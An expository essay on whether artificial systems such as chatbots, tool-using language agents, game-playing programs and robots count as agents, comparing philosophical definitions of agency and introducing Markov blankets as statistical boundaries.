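# Embodiment and real-world consequences as conditions for agency in artificial systems

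## The question and the systems it is asked about

An agent is a system that acts, like a person crossing a street, rather than one in which things merely happen, like a stone rolling down a hill. Philosophers and biologists have long argued about where to draw the line between the two. Programs now hold conversations, repair other programs, win at video games and steer robot arms, and it is an open question whether any of this is action. According to one influential family of views, a system becomes an agent only by having a body in a world that can help or hurt it. "Embodied agency" is the usual name for what these views require, but the term loosely covers at least four questions, and the answers may differ for the same system.

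1. *Does the system have a boundary?* Something must count as inside and something as outside before it makes sense to speak of the system acting on its surroundings. A cell has a membrane. For a program that runs on a dozen rented servers, it is much less clear where to draw the line.
2. *Does the boundary do causal work?* Anyone can draw a line round anything, including the left half of a table. The line does causal work if influences from outside reach the inside only by way of it, and the other way round.
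3. *Must there be a body?* And if so, must it be physical, or even alive, or would a simulated body do?
4. *Must consequences be real, or fall on the system itself?* These are really two demands. A program that trades shares can ruin a pension fund, which is as real as consequences get, and then carry on exactly as before.

The usual starting example is a living organism, which has a skin or membrane, is affected by the world through that membrane, is a body, and dies if it gets things wrong. People conflate these features because an organism has all of them. Organisms alone therefore cannot show which of the features agency depends on. Artificial systems are more useful here because engineers can supply the features one at a time.

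The answer also bears on ethics, since some philosophers treat agency as a ground of moral status, which makes a being matter morally for its own sake. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argued for a realistic possibility that "robust agency" (at least pursuing goals through beliefs, desires and intentions) suffices for moral status even without consciousness, and that some near-future AI systems will have it. They conceded that this is a more controversial basis than consciousness. Their evidence consists of capacities such as planning, memory and reasoning, none of which obviously needs a body, so a good argument that agency requires a living body would mean that software could not gain moral status this way. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) gives agency a smaller role, as a reason not to interfere with a system, and makes consciousness the baseline for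 any moral consideration. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, went further than either, arguing that a system with no experience at all could in principle be a person if it had the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They do not think that today's systems have these capacities, and they doubt that a bare language model ever will, partly because a person has to persist over time, with memory and stable commitments. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, raises a prior question, again about boundaries, of which entity associated with a language model is the candidate for moral concern.

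### Seven test systems

The list includes a *rock* as a control. A rock is physical, has a surface, and can be split by frost, but it is not an agent, so the properties it has cannot be enough for agency.

A *thermostat* adds a sensor and a switch. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, treats it as the classic simple agent because it embodies a one-line model of the world (with the switch on, the room gets warmer) and has an interface for measuring and changing that world. Long and colleagues note that a thermostat is an agent on the broadest definition, which requires only that a thing sense its environment and respond, but they set that definition aside. Someone else chose the thermostat's target temperature, and the device is largely unaffected if the room freezes.

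Those who set stricter conditions for agency often use the example of a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. According to *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), the bacterium's metabolism continually produces its parts, including the membrane that separates it from the surrounding water. This self-production also determines what is good and bad for the bacterium, so nobody has to assign it a goal. Sugar feeds the process, while certain poisons break down the membrane or the metabolism. The bacterium then changes its own relation to its surroundings by moving towards more sugar and taking it in through the membrane.

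The other four are artificial: a *chatbot*, such as ChatGPT, which exchanges text with a person; a *language agent*, a language model connected to tools, memory and a control program so that it can take many steps towards a goal; a *game-playing agent* in a virtual world; and a *robot*. These categories overlap. Long and colleagues describe Voyager, in which a language model controls a character in the video game Minecraft, and SayCan, in which a language model proposes a plan and other software maps the plan onto actions a particular robot can perform. Because of this overlap, one can keep the language model the same, change only what surrounds it, from a chat window to a game to a mechanical arm, and ask whether any of these changes produces an agent.

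### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each fragment that could come next. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the steps for OpenAI's GPT-3. Later models are larger, and many also handle images and sound, but they follow the same basic pattern.

The program first chops the input into *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. "Elephants don't play" comes to five of them. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it represents each one as a list of 12,288 numbers, to which it adds a numerical signature for the token's position in the text. The resulting grid of numbers passes through 96 blocks of computation, one after another. Each block has a step called attention, which lets the numbers at one position depend on those at others (a verb on its distant subject, say), and then a conventional neural network.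 At the end, every token in the vocabulary receives a score s, and the program turns scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the candidate tokens. T is a setting called the "temperature", and raising it makes the program draw unlikely tokens more often. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. In the elephant example, "chess" is likely and "video" (as in "video games") is possible. To produce a longer text, such as an essay, the program appends the drawn token to the input and runs the entire computation again, repeating this until it draws a special token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

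A model's *parameters* are the numbers that determine how each block transforms its input. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token in passages of existing text, about 300 billion tokens' worth for GPT-3. After each prediction, an algorithm calculates how changing each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After training, the parameters stay fixed, even during conversations, until the developer trains the model again.

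Anything that carries over from one step to the next must therefore be in the *context window*, the text that the model can process at once. It typically holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far (including the model's replies) and any pasted documents. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words; current windows are far larger. Running systems store some intermediate results to save time, but those results depend entirely on the same text and parameters. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this arrangement to the situation of the hero in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

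It matters whether the question is about the model or the chatbot. The model is a fixed function from text to probabilities of the next token, and the chatbot combines it with a procedure for drawing tokens, a web page and, usually, a person typing. Milička argues that the model alone lacks even the minimal agency of a thermostat, because it has no interface with the world. In a chat, the person largely provides that interface.

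### What tools add

In a language agent, software takes over much of what the person did. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call this software the *harness*, and name Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the most capable and widely used combinations of model and harness. The instructions in the context window describe some tools, such as a web search or a command line, and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains such a request, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model continues. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a faulty program. The model outputs a request to run the program's tests, the harness runs them and adds the error message to the context, and the model then outputs an edit to a file. This continues until the tests pass or something stops the process. The harness may also save notes to a file and put them back into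 the context days later, which gives the system a memory that outlasts the window.

None of this requires changing the model's parameters. Yet the effects differ greatly from those of a chat, because a command can delete a file whether or not a person reads the output first. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, which in testing found serious vulnerabilities in all major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them, in almost every case with no human guidance after an initial prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros write that the tools define the "bodies" of such systems. They put the word in quotation marks, and it is reasonable to ask whether such systems could ever have bodies in the literal sense.

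### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement learning* is the branch of AI that trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation and selects an action; the environment then returns a new observation and a number, the *reward*. The program's rule for selecting actions is its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

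where the r's are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Textbooks in the field call any program in this role an "agent", including one that plays noughts and crosses, so the word by itself settles nothing here.

Much of the best-known work has been on games. One example in Long and colleagues is MuZero, which reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. It learns a model of how the game responds to moves and uses that model to plan. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent moves about a three-dimensional virtual world and picks up new tasks from a few attempts, helped by a memory component that encodes what it has recently observed. Such a program has a body of sorts, with a position and a field of view, though all of it is data.

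Developers also train language models by this method. People rate a model's answers, and the training procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. The outputs have a consequence for the model because they lead to changes in its parameters, but this usually stops when training ends. A finished chess program gets no reward for winning, and losing doesn't change it. The reward is a quantity in an algorithm, chosen by the designers, and may not be something the program enjoys or needs. Whether it ever gives the program something at stake is disputed.

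### Predicting and intervening

Explaining what it means for a boundary to have causal effects requires two ideas from the theory of causation, which are standardly illustrated with a barometer. A storm is more likely when the barometer's needle drops, but pushing the needle down doesn't affect the weather.

An example with invented numbers shows why a barometer's needle is good evidence of a storm. Out of 1,000 days, air pressure is low on 200, and 160 of those have storms. Of the other 800 days, 40 have storms. The needle points to "low" on 90% of the low-pressure days and, wrongly, on 10% of the others. That makes 260 days with a low needle, and 148 of them have storms. The chance of a storm is therefore 57% when the needle is low, compared with 20% on an arbitrary day.

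Now suppose that one already knows the pressure. On a low-pressure day the chance of a storm is 80%, wherever the needle points. In symbols,

P(storm | pressure, needle) = P(storm | pressure)

This is *conditional independence*. Two things that go together in the raw records, here the needle and the storm, give no further information about each other once a third thing is known. The third thing is then said to screen one off from the other.

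An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. If somebody forces the needle to "low" every morning, storms still come on 20% of days, because the person, rather than the air pressure, now determines the needle's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories built on this contrast, on which causes are things that can be manipulated to change their effects. The same encyclopedia's *Causal Models* explains that a causal model has to specify both which variables are independent of each other and what would happen under an intervention.

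A variable can screen off two others from each other without being a causal gateway between them, and this matters for boundaries. In a thermostat, before the heating has had time to warm the room, the room's temperature affects the sensor, and the sensor affects the switch. Once the sensor's reading is known, the room's temperature gives no further information about the switch. The sensor therefore screens off the switch from the room, in the same statistical pattern as air pressure screens off a storm from a barometer's needle. The sensor is also a gateway, because heating the room affects the switch only through the sensor, whereas air pressure is not, because neither the needle nor the storm affects the other. The *Markov blanket*, the statistical notion of a boundary that figures in much of the debate over agency, is defined by screening off. Somebody who only observed these three variables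 in each system could not tell from the pattern of independence which system had a gateway in the middle, but could find out by heating the room or pushing the needle.

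## What counts as an agent

A boundary that outside influences must pass through is not enough to make something an agent. A rock has one, since heat from outside reaches its middle only through its surface. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what else agency requires. A bacterium, for example, is the model case of an agent under one definition but does not qualify under another.

### Acting on beliefs and desires

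Philosophers of action usually start from Donald Davidson's view that an event is an action when the agent's beliefs and desires cause it and give a reason for it. For example, a person who wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen switches on the light to get there. If they had stumbled against the switch instead, the light would still have come on, but no belief or desire would explain why.

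Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, drew three criteria for AI from this view:

- *Intentionality*: the system grounds its actions in its own beliefs, desires or plans.
- *Rationality*: its decisions follow, logically or probabilistically, from its understanding of the world.
- *Explainability*: an observer can explain its actions as effects of those states.

Explainability is an odd condition for agency if it depends on how good the observer is, since a person whose motives baffle everyone still acts. The criterion makes more sense if it requires that the right causes exist, whether or not anyone can find them.

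Wilson and colleagues then simulated a system that meets the criteria. They used active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience that treats both perception and action as ways of bringing predictions and observations into line. The system's beliefs are probabilities for states of the world that it cannot observe directly. Its desires are the high prior probabilities it gives to the observations it prefers. It picks the action with the lowest *expected free energy*, a score that is lower for actions likely to bring preferred observations or reduce uncertainty.

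The system starts at the junction of a T-shaped maze and makes two moves. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, with even odds as to which is which. Both arms are traps, so whatever the system observes on entering one, it goes on observing. It can also step down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. To measure agency at each point, Wilson and colleagues used *empowerment*, a measure of how much control a system has over what it will observe next:

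empowerment = max I(A; O)

A is the action, O is the next observation, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information that the action provides about the observation. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions. At the junction, going left and going right both lead to cheese or shock with even odds, so the system cannot distinguish them by their expected results. It effectively has two options, entering an arm or going to the cue, which give it log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. Wilson and colleagues call this intermediate agency. In a trap, the system has zero bits, which they call low agency. After the cue, each of the three moves leads to a different, known observation, so it has log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, which they call high agency.

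Empowerment fits Davidson's view less well than the criteria do. It assumes that the system could choose any action, whatever it prefers. Wilson and colleagues point out that if preferences are taken into account, a cheese-loving system always goes to the cue and then to the cheese, so its "actual" empowerment is zero throughout. Yet this is the system whose behaviour is best explained by its beliefs and desires. A thermostat whose two switch settings reliably produce two different temperatures also has one bit of control over the result, as much as the maze system has at the junction. Having options may well matter for agency, but so does the reason for choosing one, which empowerment does not measure.

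Language models do fairly well on the belief-and-desire approach. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that such models are agents, but grant that it is hard to exclude them if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world. A model can infer from a forecast of rain that one should take an umbrella, but it is less clear that anything in the model functions as a desire. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, object to the vocabulary because a model transforms large arrays of numbers, and calling some of them "beliefs" adds nothing to the mathematics. That is true, but descriptions of people's nerve cells don't contain the word "belief" either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) avoids the dispute by describing AI agency without requiring humanlike mental states.

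### Agency as a useful description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained agency in terms of how observers predict behavior. An observer can predict a planet's path from physics alone, but to predict a chess opponent's moves, it is far more practical to assume that the opponent wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this strategy the *intentional stance*, and on his view there may be no fact about agency beyond how well the stance predicts behavior.

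Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A "device" description states directly which outputs follow which inputs. An "agent" description states a function that the system optimises, and the behaviour follows from that. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent, based only on what it does:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) P(agent) / P(behaviour)

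Orseau and colleagues illustrated this with objects moving about a simple grid. Suppose an object moves round newly placed walls to reach its usual square, and that this path has a probability of 0.2 on the agent descriptions and 0.01 on the device descriptions (both numbers are invented). An observer who began with even odds should now be 95% confident that the object is an agent, while an observer who began at 1% should be at about 17%. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because two observers can see the same behaviour and reason correctly, yet reach different probabilities.

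This approach requires no access to a system's internals, which is an advantage with commercial software. It also sets few limits on what counts as an agent. A chatbot is an agent to the extent that an observer can better predict its replies by assuming that it is trying to answer the question.

### Learning from outcomes

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system is an agent depends on why it behaves as it does, since two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state because that state correlates with some feature of its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets qualifies. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, also qualifies. During training it developed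 internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas and learned to output "panda" when they occur, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

He argues that the missing element is sensitivity to what an output leads to. On his "instrumental view", a system is an agent if and only if it selects some of its outputs in response to inputs as a result of a process that includes learning, and this process is sensitive to *instrumental value*. To be sensitive in this way, the process must draw on information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must work to promote a specific kind of feedback over a whole episode.

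Reinforcement learning fits this description. In the variant known as Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it shifts that estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. Say that a move in a game scores nothing but opens up a move worth 10 points, that γ is 0.9, and that the program has so far valued the opening move at 0. The expression comes to 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, so the program raises its estimate and becomes more likely to make the move again. It makes the move for the sake of what comes next. AlexNet could not learn anything of the kind, since its label for one photograph has no influence on which photograph follows.

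On this account, whether a system is an agent depends heavily on how it was trained. A trained program that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. A second program that learned to copy the first one's moves from examples is not an agent, even if the two play identically. Butlin presented this as a thought experiment, but something close to it is now routine. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how DeepSeek trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning and used a large "teacher" model to write reasoning examples, from which smaller models learned by prediction. If reinforcement learning makes the teacher an agent, the smaller models only imitate an agent, at least until they receive such training themselves. Some will reject the account for this reason, since a user deciding how far to trust the two systems may find no difference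 between them.

Butlin concludes that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. In training, a model's guess at one word does not affect which text it sees next. For a language-producing system to be an agent, he requires training in which outputs affect later inputs, and a way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Developers meet both requirements when they train a language agent by rewarding it for finishing a long task, such as repairing a program. Many of today's language agents therefore probably meet Butlin's standard for agency, though the models underlying such systems when he wrote did not.

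### Capability and independence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, takes a much more permissive view. As Barandiaran and Almendros summarise it, an agent must be able to perform some actions and have enough autonomy to perform them without outside control. Its environment may consist entirely of information, so software qualifies easily, and Floridi describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros find this too liberal because it doesn't separate actions from other outputs. Reaching for a bicycle is an action because it has a purpose, whereas being blown towards it by the wind is not.

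In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require more independence than the ability to run unattended. For them, an agent is something that things can be "up to". A Mars rover can do remarkable things by itself, but whether to explore is not up to the rover. They require that three factors always influence what an agent does: its own accessible history, the range of things it is able to do, and its environment. Its actions must also change these factors. An agent doesn't have to be alive or conscious, and being alive isn't enough to make something an agent. A bacterium isn't one on this account, because single-celled organisms react to light the way the rest of their kind do, regardless of what they have lived through as individuals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents either, but thought that systems combining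 a model with a memory of its own past could bring them closer. Language agents that keep notes from one task to the next are a step in that direction.

### Systems that maintain themselves

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the definition most favorable to counting the bacterium as an agent. The paper belongs to *enactivism*, a school of thought that explains minds through the activity by which living things maintain themselves. Barandiaran and his colleagues surveyed definitions from robotics, biology and computing and found they shared the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They examined each part of this idea and arrived at three conditions for agency.

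*Individuality* requires that the system distinguish itself from its surroundings. Anyone can group a desk, a lamp and a pen as a "workplace", but nothing in the workplace holds them together as a unit. A robot's parts are mechanically connected, but Barandiaran and colleagues argue that robots usually count as agents only because of this connection and because a designer finds the whole useful. A bacterium, by contrast, is a unit because it produces its own parts.

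*Interactional asymmetry* requires that the system be the source of its activity. This proved hard to pin down. One might say that the source is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics on which changes come first do not help much either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move through the air in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues instead look for control over the conditions of the interaction:

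dS/dt = F(S, E)
dE/dt = G(S, E)
Δp = H(S)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and p stands for the background conditions of their interaction that the system can alter. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. A diver who pushes off with the legs, for example, alters the background conditions by swapping an interaction with solid ground for one with air and gravity. Typically, only the system has an equation like the third, which has to hold only some of the time. A bacterium meets this condition by changing the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that propel it, and so changing how it moves through the sugar around it.

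*Normativity* requires that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A bacterium that swims away from its food fails by such a standard, because it needs the food to survive. A planet's motion does not meet this condition, because a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

Barandiaran and colleagues tested the conditions on cases that meet some of them but not others. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors serve no norm. A kitten has to stay warm to live, so being warmed by its mother satisfies a norm of its own, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all the conditions.

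In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes. Each process must depend on at least one other, enable at least one other, and run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also change its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, being alive is enough to meet this definition but not necessary, since the processes could be habits or social practices instead of chemical reactions. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the conditions do not mention being alive.

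The definitions compare as follows on the features that an organism has all at once.

| What makes something an agent | Boundary | Body | Feedback | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires cause its actions: Davidson, Wilson and colleagues | Needed to say whose beliefs they are; an observer may draw it | None | In the simulated version, observations that update beliefs | Preferences, which need not concern survival |
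| The description is useful: Dennett, Orseau and colleagues | Whatever the observer chooses to describe | None | None required | None; the goal belongs to the description |
| It learned from outcomes: Butlin | A division between inputs and outputs | None | Essential during learning | A reward, which need not affect survival |
| It is capable and independent: Floridi | Enough to tell outside control from its own | None | It affects its environment and is open to effects from it | None |
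| Its own history shapes what it does: van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | An individual with its own past | Some means of acting; it need not be alive | Its actions change what it can do later | Goals, but not survival |
| It maintains itself: Barandiaran and colleagues | One that the system produces | A self-sustaining network, living or not | Its actions must help to sustain it | Its own continuation |

### The case against language models

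Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent must meet all three conditions.
2. A language model lacks individuality. People and machines outside it produce and maintain it, and its own activity does not even affect it directly. It is also unclear whether "the system" is the text being processed, the model or the hardware.
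3. It lacks normativity. It does not risk falling apart if it fails to act. Its developers chose the measure of error that shaped it, and it doesn't register its mistakes unless someone asks it to look for them.
4. It meets interactional asymmetry only in part. It has no internal state and waits for a prompt, which sets its course.
5. So it is not an agent.

"Transforming Agency" classifies a large language model as an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation, rather than as an agent. The paper argues that the model performs operations, which people can interpret as having a purpose, but not actions, whose purpose comes from within the system that performs them.

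Much of this describes a chatbot answering one prompt at a time. The charge of passivity (premise 4) loses the most force when the system is instead a language agent that repairs a program and has a folder of notes from earlier sessions. The model's parameters still hold no record of the session, but the notes and the context do, and they are part of the system. After the opening request, much of the text the model processes comes from commands that its own outputs triggered. The agent can also change how it interacts with the environment, for example by writing a script that filters a log file before any of the log reaches the context. This looks like a change in p that depends on S. It hardly matters that a person set the agent going, since sugar sets the bacterium going and plenty of human action starts with a request.

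Barandiaran and Almendros anticipate some of this. They accept that a model with added memory, planning and tools can "partially escape" its reactive nature, but they say it still lacks norms and individuality of its own. If so, their argument depends on premises 2 and 3, and premise 4 adds little to them.

Premise 3 combines several claims, some weaker than others. The claim about unnoticed mistakes is out of date for the repair agent. When a test fails, the error message leads the agent to try a different edit, without anyone asking whether something went wrong. A bacterium's failures also reach it as signals from outside, so the objection that the error message is only another prompt would apply to the bacterium too.

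The user chose the agent's goal, and any smaller goals the agent sets itself serve that one. But Barandiaran and colleagues allow for social norms as well as norms that originate inside the individual, provided that the individual internalises the social norms and that success or failure has some effect on it. In Butlin's view, a system can acquire norms through training by reward, because what it learned to do for the sake of reward can then go well or badly by that standard.

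The premise is strongest regarding the effect of failure. If the repair fails, the repair agent may write a note that changes what it does next time, but its survival doesn't depend on the repair. A system is *precarious* if it will cease to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself, and the repair agent is not precarious.

That leaves individuality (premise 2), which a language agent's folder of notes does not provide because the notes are too durable. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a human self as a mesh of habits, in which people act out of habit and acting maintains the habits. A language agent's notes similarly shape what it does, and what it does changes the notes. But the full definition also requires that each part would run down if cut off from the others. A habit fades without practice, while a file on an idle disk can stay readable for years.

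One could also look for self-maintenance in the company that runs the model. The company keeps its servers running because customers pay for the model's work, and the model works because the servers run. The self-sustaining unit would then be the company, with the model as one of its parts. Enactivists could accept this. Tomczyk argues that their concept of agency, unlike the one based on intentions, can cover groups and combinations of people and machines. However, counting the company as an agent would not make the language agent itself an agent.

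The argument that chatbots are not agents also applies to language agents, but with less support. It now depends on the requirement that an agent produce and sustain itself, and it gives anyone who does not accept that requirement little reason to deny that a language agent acts. The requirement also goes beyond the common core from which Barandiaran and colleagues started, which requires only that the system be distinguishable from its environment. It would take a further argument to show that the system must distinguish itself.

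### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asked whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or something that people merely ascribe to them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of whom work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, take a position close to the second view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adopt Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, with adaptivity separated out as a fourth, and argue that one can apply each only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices about what to count.

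Their argument about the boundary between agent and environment begins with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick that a person is using may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. Software allows even more freedom in where to draw the boundary. If a program uses a neural network to process its observations, we can count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. This choice can change important things, such as which policy is optimal.

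One argument, based on the causal definition of agents by Kenton and others, is that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables one includes in a causal model. Any system with outputs can also be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. A mathematical version of this problem arises in research that tries to infer rewards from behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes no choice worse than any other. Ruling out such readings requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

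Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes one counts. A fixed rule that assigns an output to every input is adaptive if it is enough for the output to vary with the input, but not if the rule itself must change. For example, a language model with fixed parameters gives different replies as a conversation proceeds, using the same rule throughout.

In a widely used software version of the T-maze, for example, the observations include the system's position as well as cheese, shocks and cues. Wilson and colleagues note that every move then leads to a different set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Their result of "intermediate agency" at the junction appears only if the observations exclude position, even though the maze itself is the same.

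Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof, no precise definition of a frame, and no account of how to choose one. They also call the choices "arbitrary", which is stronger than their examples support, because some choices may be better than others even if the verdict depends on which one is made. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, so observers who measure different speeds still agree about the facts. Without such rules for agency, it is hard to know whether two frames give different views of one property or measure different things.

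An enactivist can reply that some systems leave the observer no such choice. Barandiaran and colleagues had already argued that if agents exist only because an observer draws a boundary around them, someone must also draw a boundary around the observer, and so on without end. The regress stops if some things produce their own boundaries. A bacterium's reactions maintain its membrane whether or not anyone is observing, and a poison that breaks down the membrane is bad for the bacterium however an observer describes it. An observer could still interpret the bacterium as having the goal of being poisoned, in the way that Abel and colleagues describe, but that interpretation would ignore the reactions that keep the bacterium in existence.

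The regress is less decisive than it looks, because someone measuring a thermostat's agency can take their own existence for granted, just as one can use a ruler without a theory of rulers. The appeal to self-maintenance is better because observers can check which processes depend on which. Barandiaran and colleagues accept, however, that self-sustaining networks exist at several levels in the same body, including metabolism, the immune system and habits, and their definition makes a system an agent only "for a particular coupling" with its environment. An observer therefore still has to choose a level and an interaction, but after that, whether the system is an agent doesn't depend on the observer.

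This reply works for the bacterium but not for software. A language agent has no process that maintains its model, notes and tools as a unit against decay, so it doesn't draw its own boundary in the enactivist sense, and the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe fully applies to it. Determining where such a system ends, rather than simply choosing, requires some other kind of boundary.

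## Markov blankets: a boundary defined by statistics

One candidate for the boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Anyone with enough measurements could in principle find one without looking for a membrane or deciding what the system is for. Some researchers also make the much stronger claim that anything with a Markov blanket will behave as if it were perceiving its surroundings and acting on them. If they are right, a boundary alone would be nearly enough to make something an agent.

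### Blankets in a graph

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced Markov blankets for graphs in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from one variable to another that it influences. He defined a variable's blanket as its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (the variables it influences) and the other parents of its children (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020, *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*).

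*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with seven numbered nodes. Node 5 has nodes 2 and 3 as parents and nodes 6 and 7 as children, and node 4 is another parent of those children. The blanket of node 5 is therefore {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}. Someone who knows the values of those five nodes learns nothing more about node 5 from node 1.

Node 4 belongs to the blanket, even though it neither influences node 5 nor depends on it, because the two nodes have a shared effect. Once that effect is known, information about one cause is evidence about the other. Suppose that either rain or a sprinkler can make a path wet, and that the two are otherwise unrelated. A person who sees the wet path and then learns that the sprinkler was off can conclude that it rained. So if the path is in the blanket of "rain", the sprinkler has to be in it too.

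A variable usually has many Markov blankets, because adding variables to a blanket gives another blanket. Pearl calls a blanket that contains no smaller blanket a *Markov boundary*, as *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* explains.

For a system with many variables inside it, the requirement is

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

The left side is the probability that the inside and the outside are each in a particular state, given the state of the blanket. The right side multiplies the two separate probabilities, as one would for two unconnected coin tosses.

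### A storm, a sensor and a machine

Suppose that a storm has probability 0.5, that a sensor reports the weather correctly with probability 0.9, and that a machine copies the sensor's reading with probability 0.8 and otherwise shows the opposite. The machine can show "storm" in two ways, by copying a "storm" reading or by reversing a "calm" one:

P(machine "storm" | storm) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
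P(machine "storm" | calm) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The weather affects what the machine shows. But when the sensor reads "storm", the machine shows "storm" with probability 0.8, whether or not there is a storm. The formula also holds. Given that reading, the probability of a real storm is 0.9, and the probability that there is a real storm and the machine shows "storm" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The sensor is therefore a Markov blanket between the machine and the weather.

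If the machine also had a microphone that picked up thunder, the weather would still make a difference to the machine on days with the same sensor reading, so the blanket would have to include the microphone. An observer who didn't know about the microphone could notice this remaining dependence on the weather and infer that the blanket was missing something.

### Internal, external, sensory and active states

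In this example, nothing the machine does affects the weather. The neuroscientist Karl Friston wanted an account of living things, which need to affect their surroundings and be affected by them. He also used the blanket as the boundary of a physical thing, whereas Pearl had used it as a tool for reasoning about a graph.

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) divides the blanket into *sensory states*, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active states*, through which the inside affects the outside. In a cell, the internal states are those of the chemistry inside it, and the external states are those of its surroundings. The sensory states are those of the membrane's surface, and the active states are those of structures such as the actin filaments, which are part of the cell's internal scaffolding. For a brain, the blanket would be the sense organs and the muscles.

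Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, express the division in four equations. With η for external states, s for sensory, a for active and μ for internal, they are:

dη/dt = f₁(η, s, a) + noise
ds/dt = f₂(η, s, a) + noise
da/dt = f₃(s, a, μ) + noise
dμ/dt = f₄(s, a, μ) + noise

Each line gives the rate at which one kind of state changes, and the noise in each line is independent of the noise in the others. Internal states do not appear in the brackets of the first two lines, so they cannot directly change external or sensory states. External states do not appear in the brackets of the last two, so they cannot directly change active or internal states. The equations allow every other influence.

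These gaps are enough to produce the independence. The probability of a complete history of the system is a product of four factors, one for each equation, and no factor contains both η and μ. Once the histories of s and a are fixed, the product therefore splits into one part involving only the outside and another involving only the inside.

The result concerns whole histories, which Friston and colleagues call *paths*. The state of the blanket at a single moment may not be enough. Suppose last night's storm soaked the ground and left an entry in the machine's memory, but the sensor now reads "calm". An observer who has only the current reading can learn something about the memory from the wet ground, but the ground adds nothing for an observer who has the sensor's complete record.

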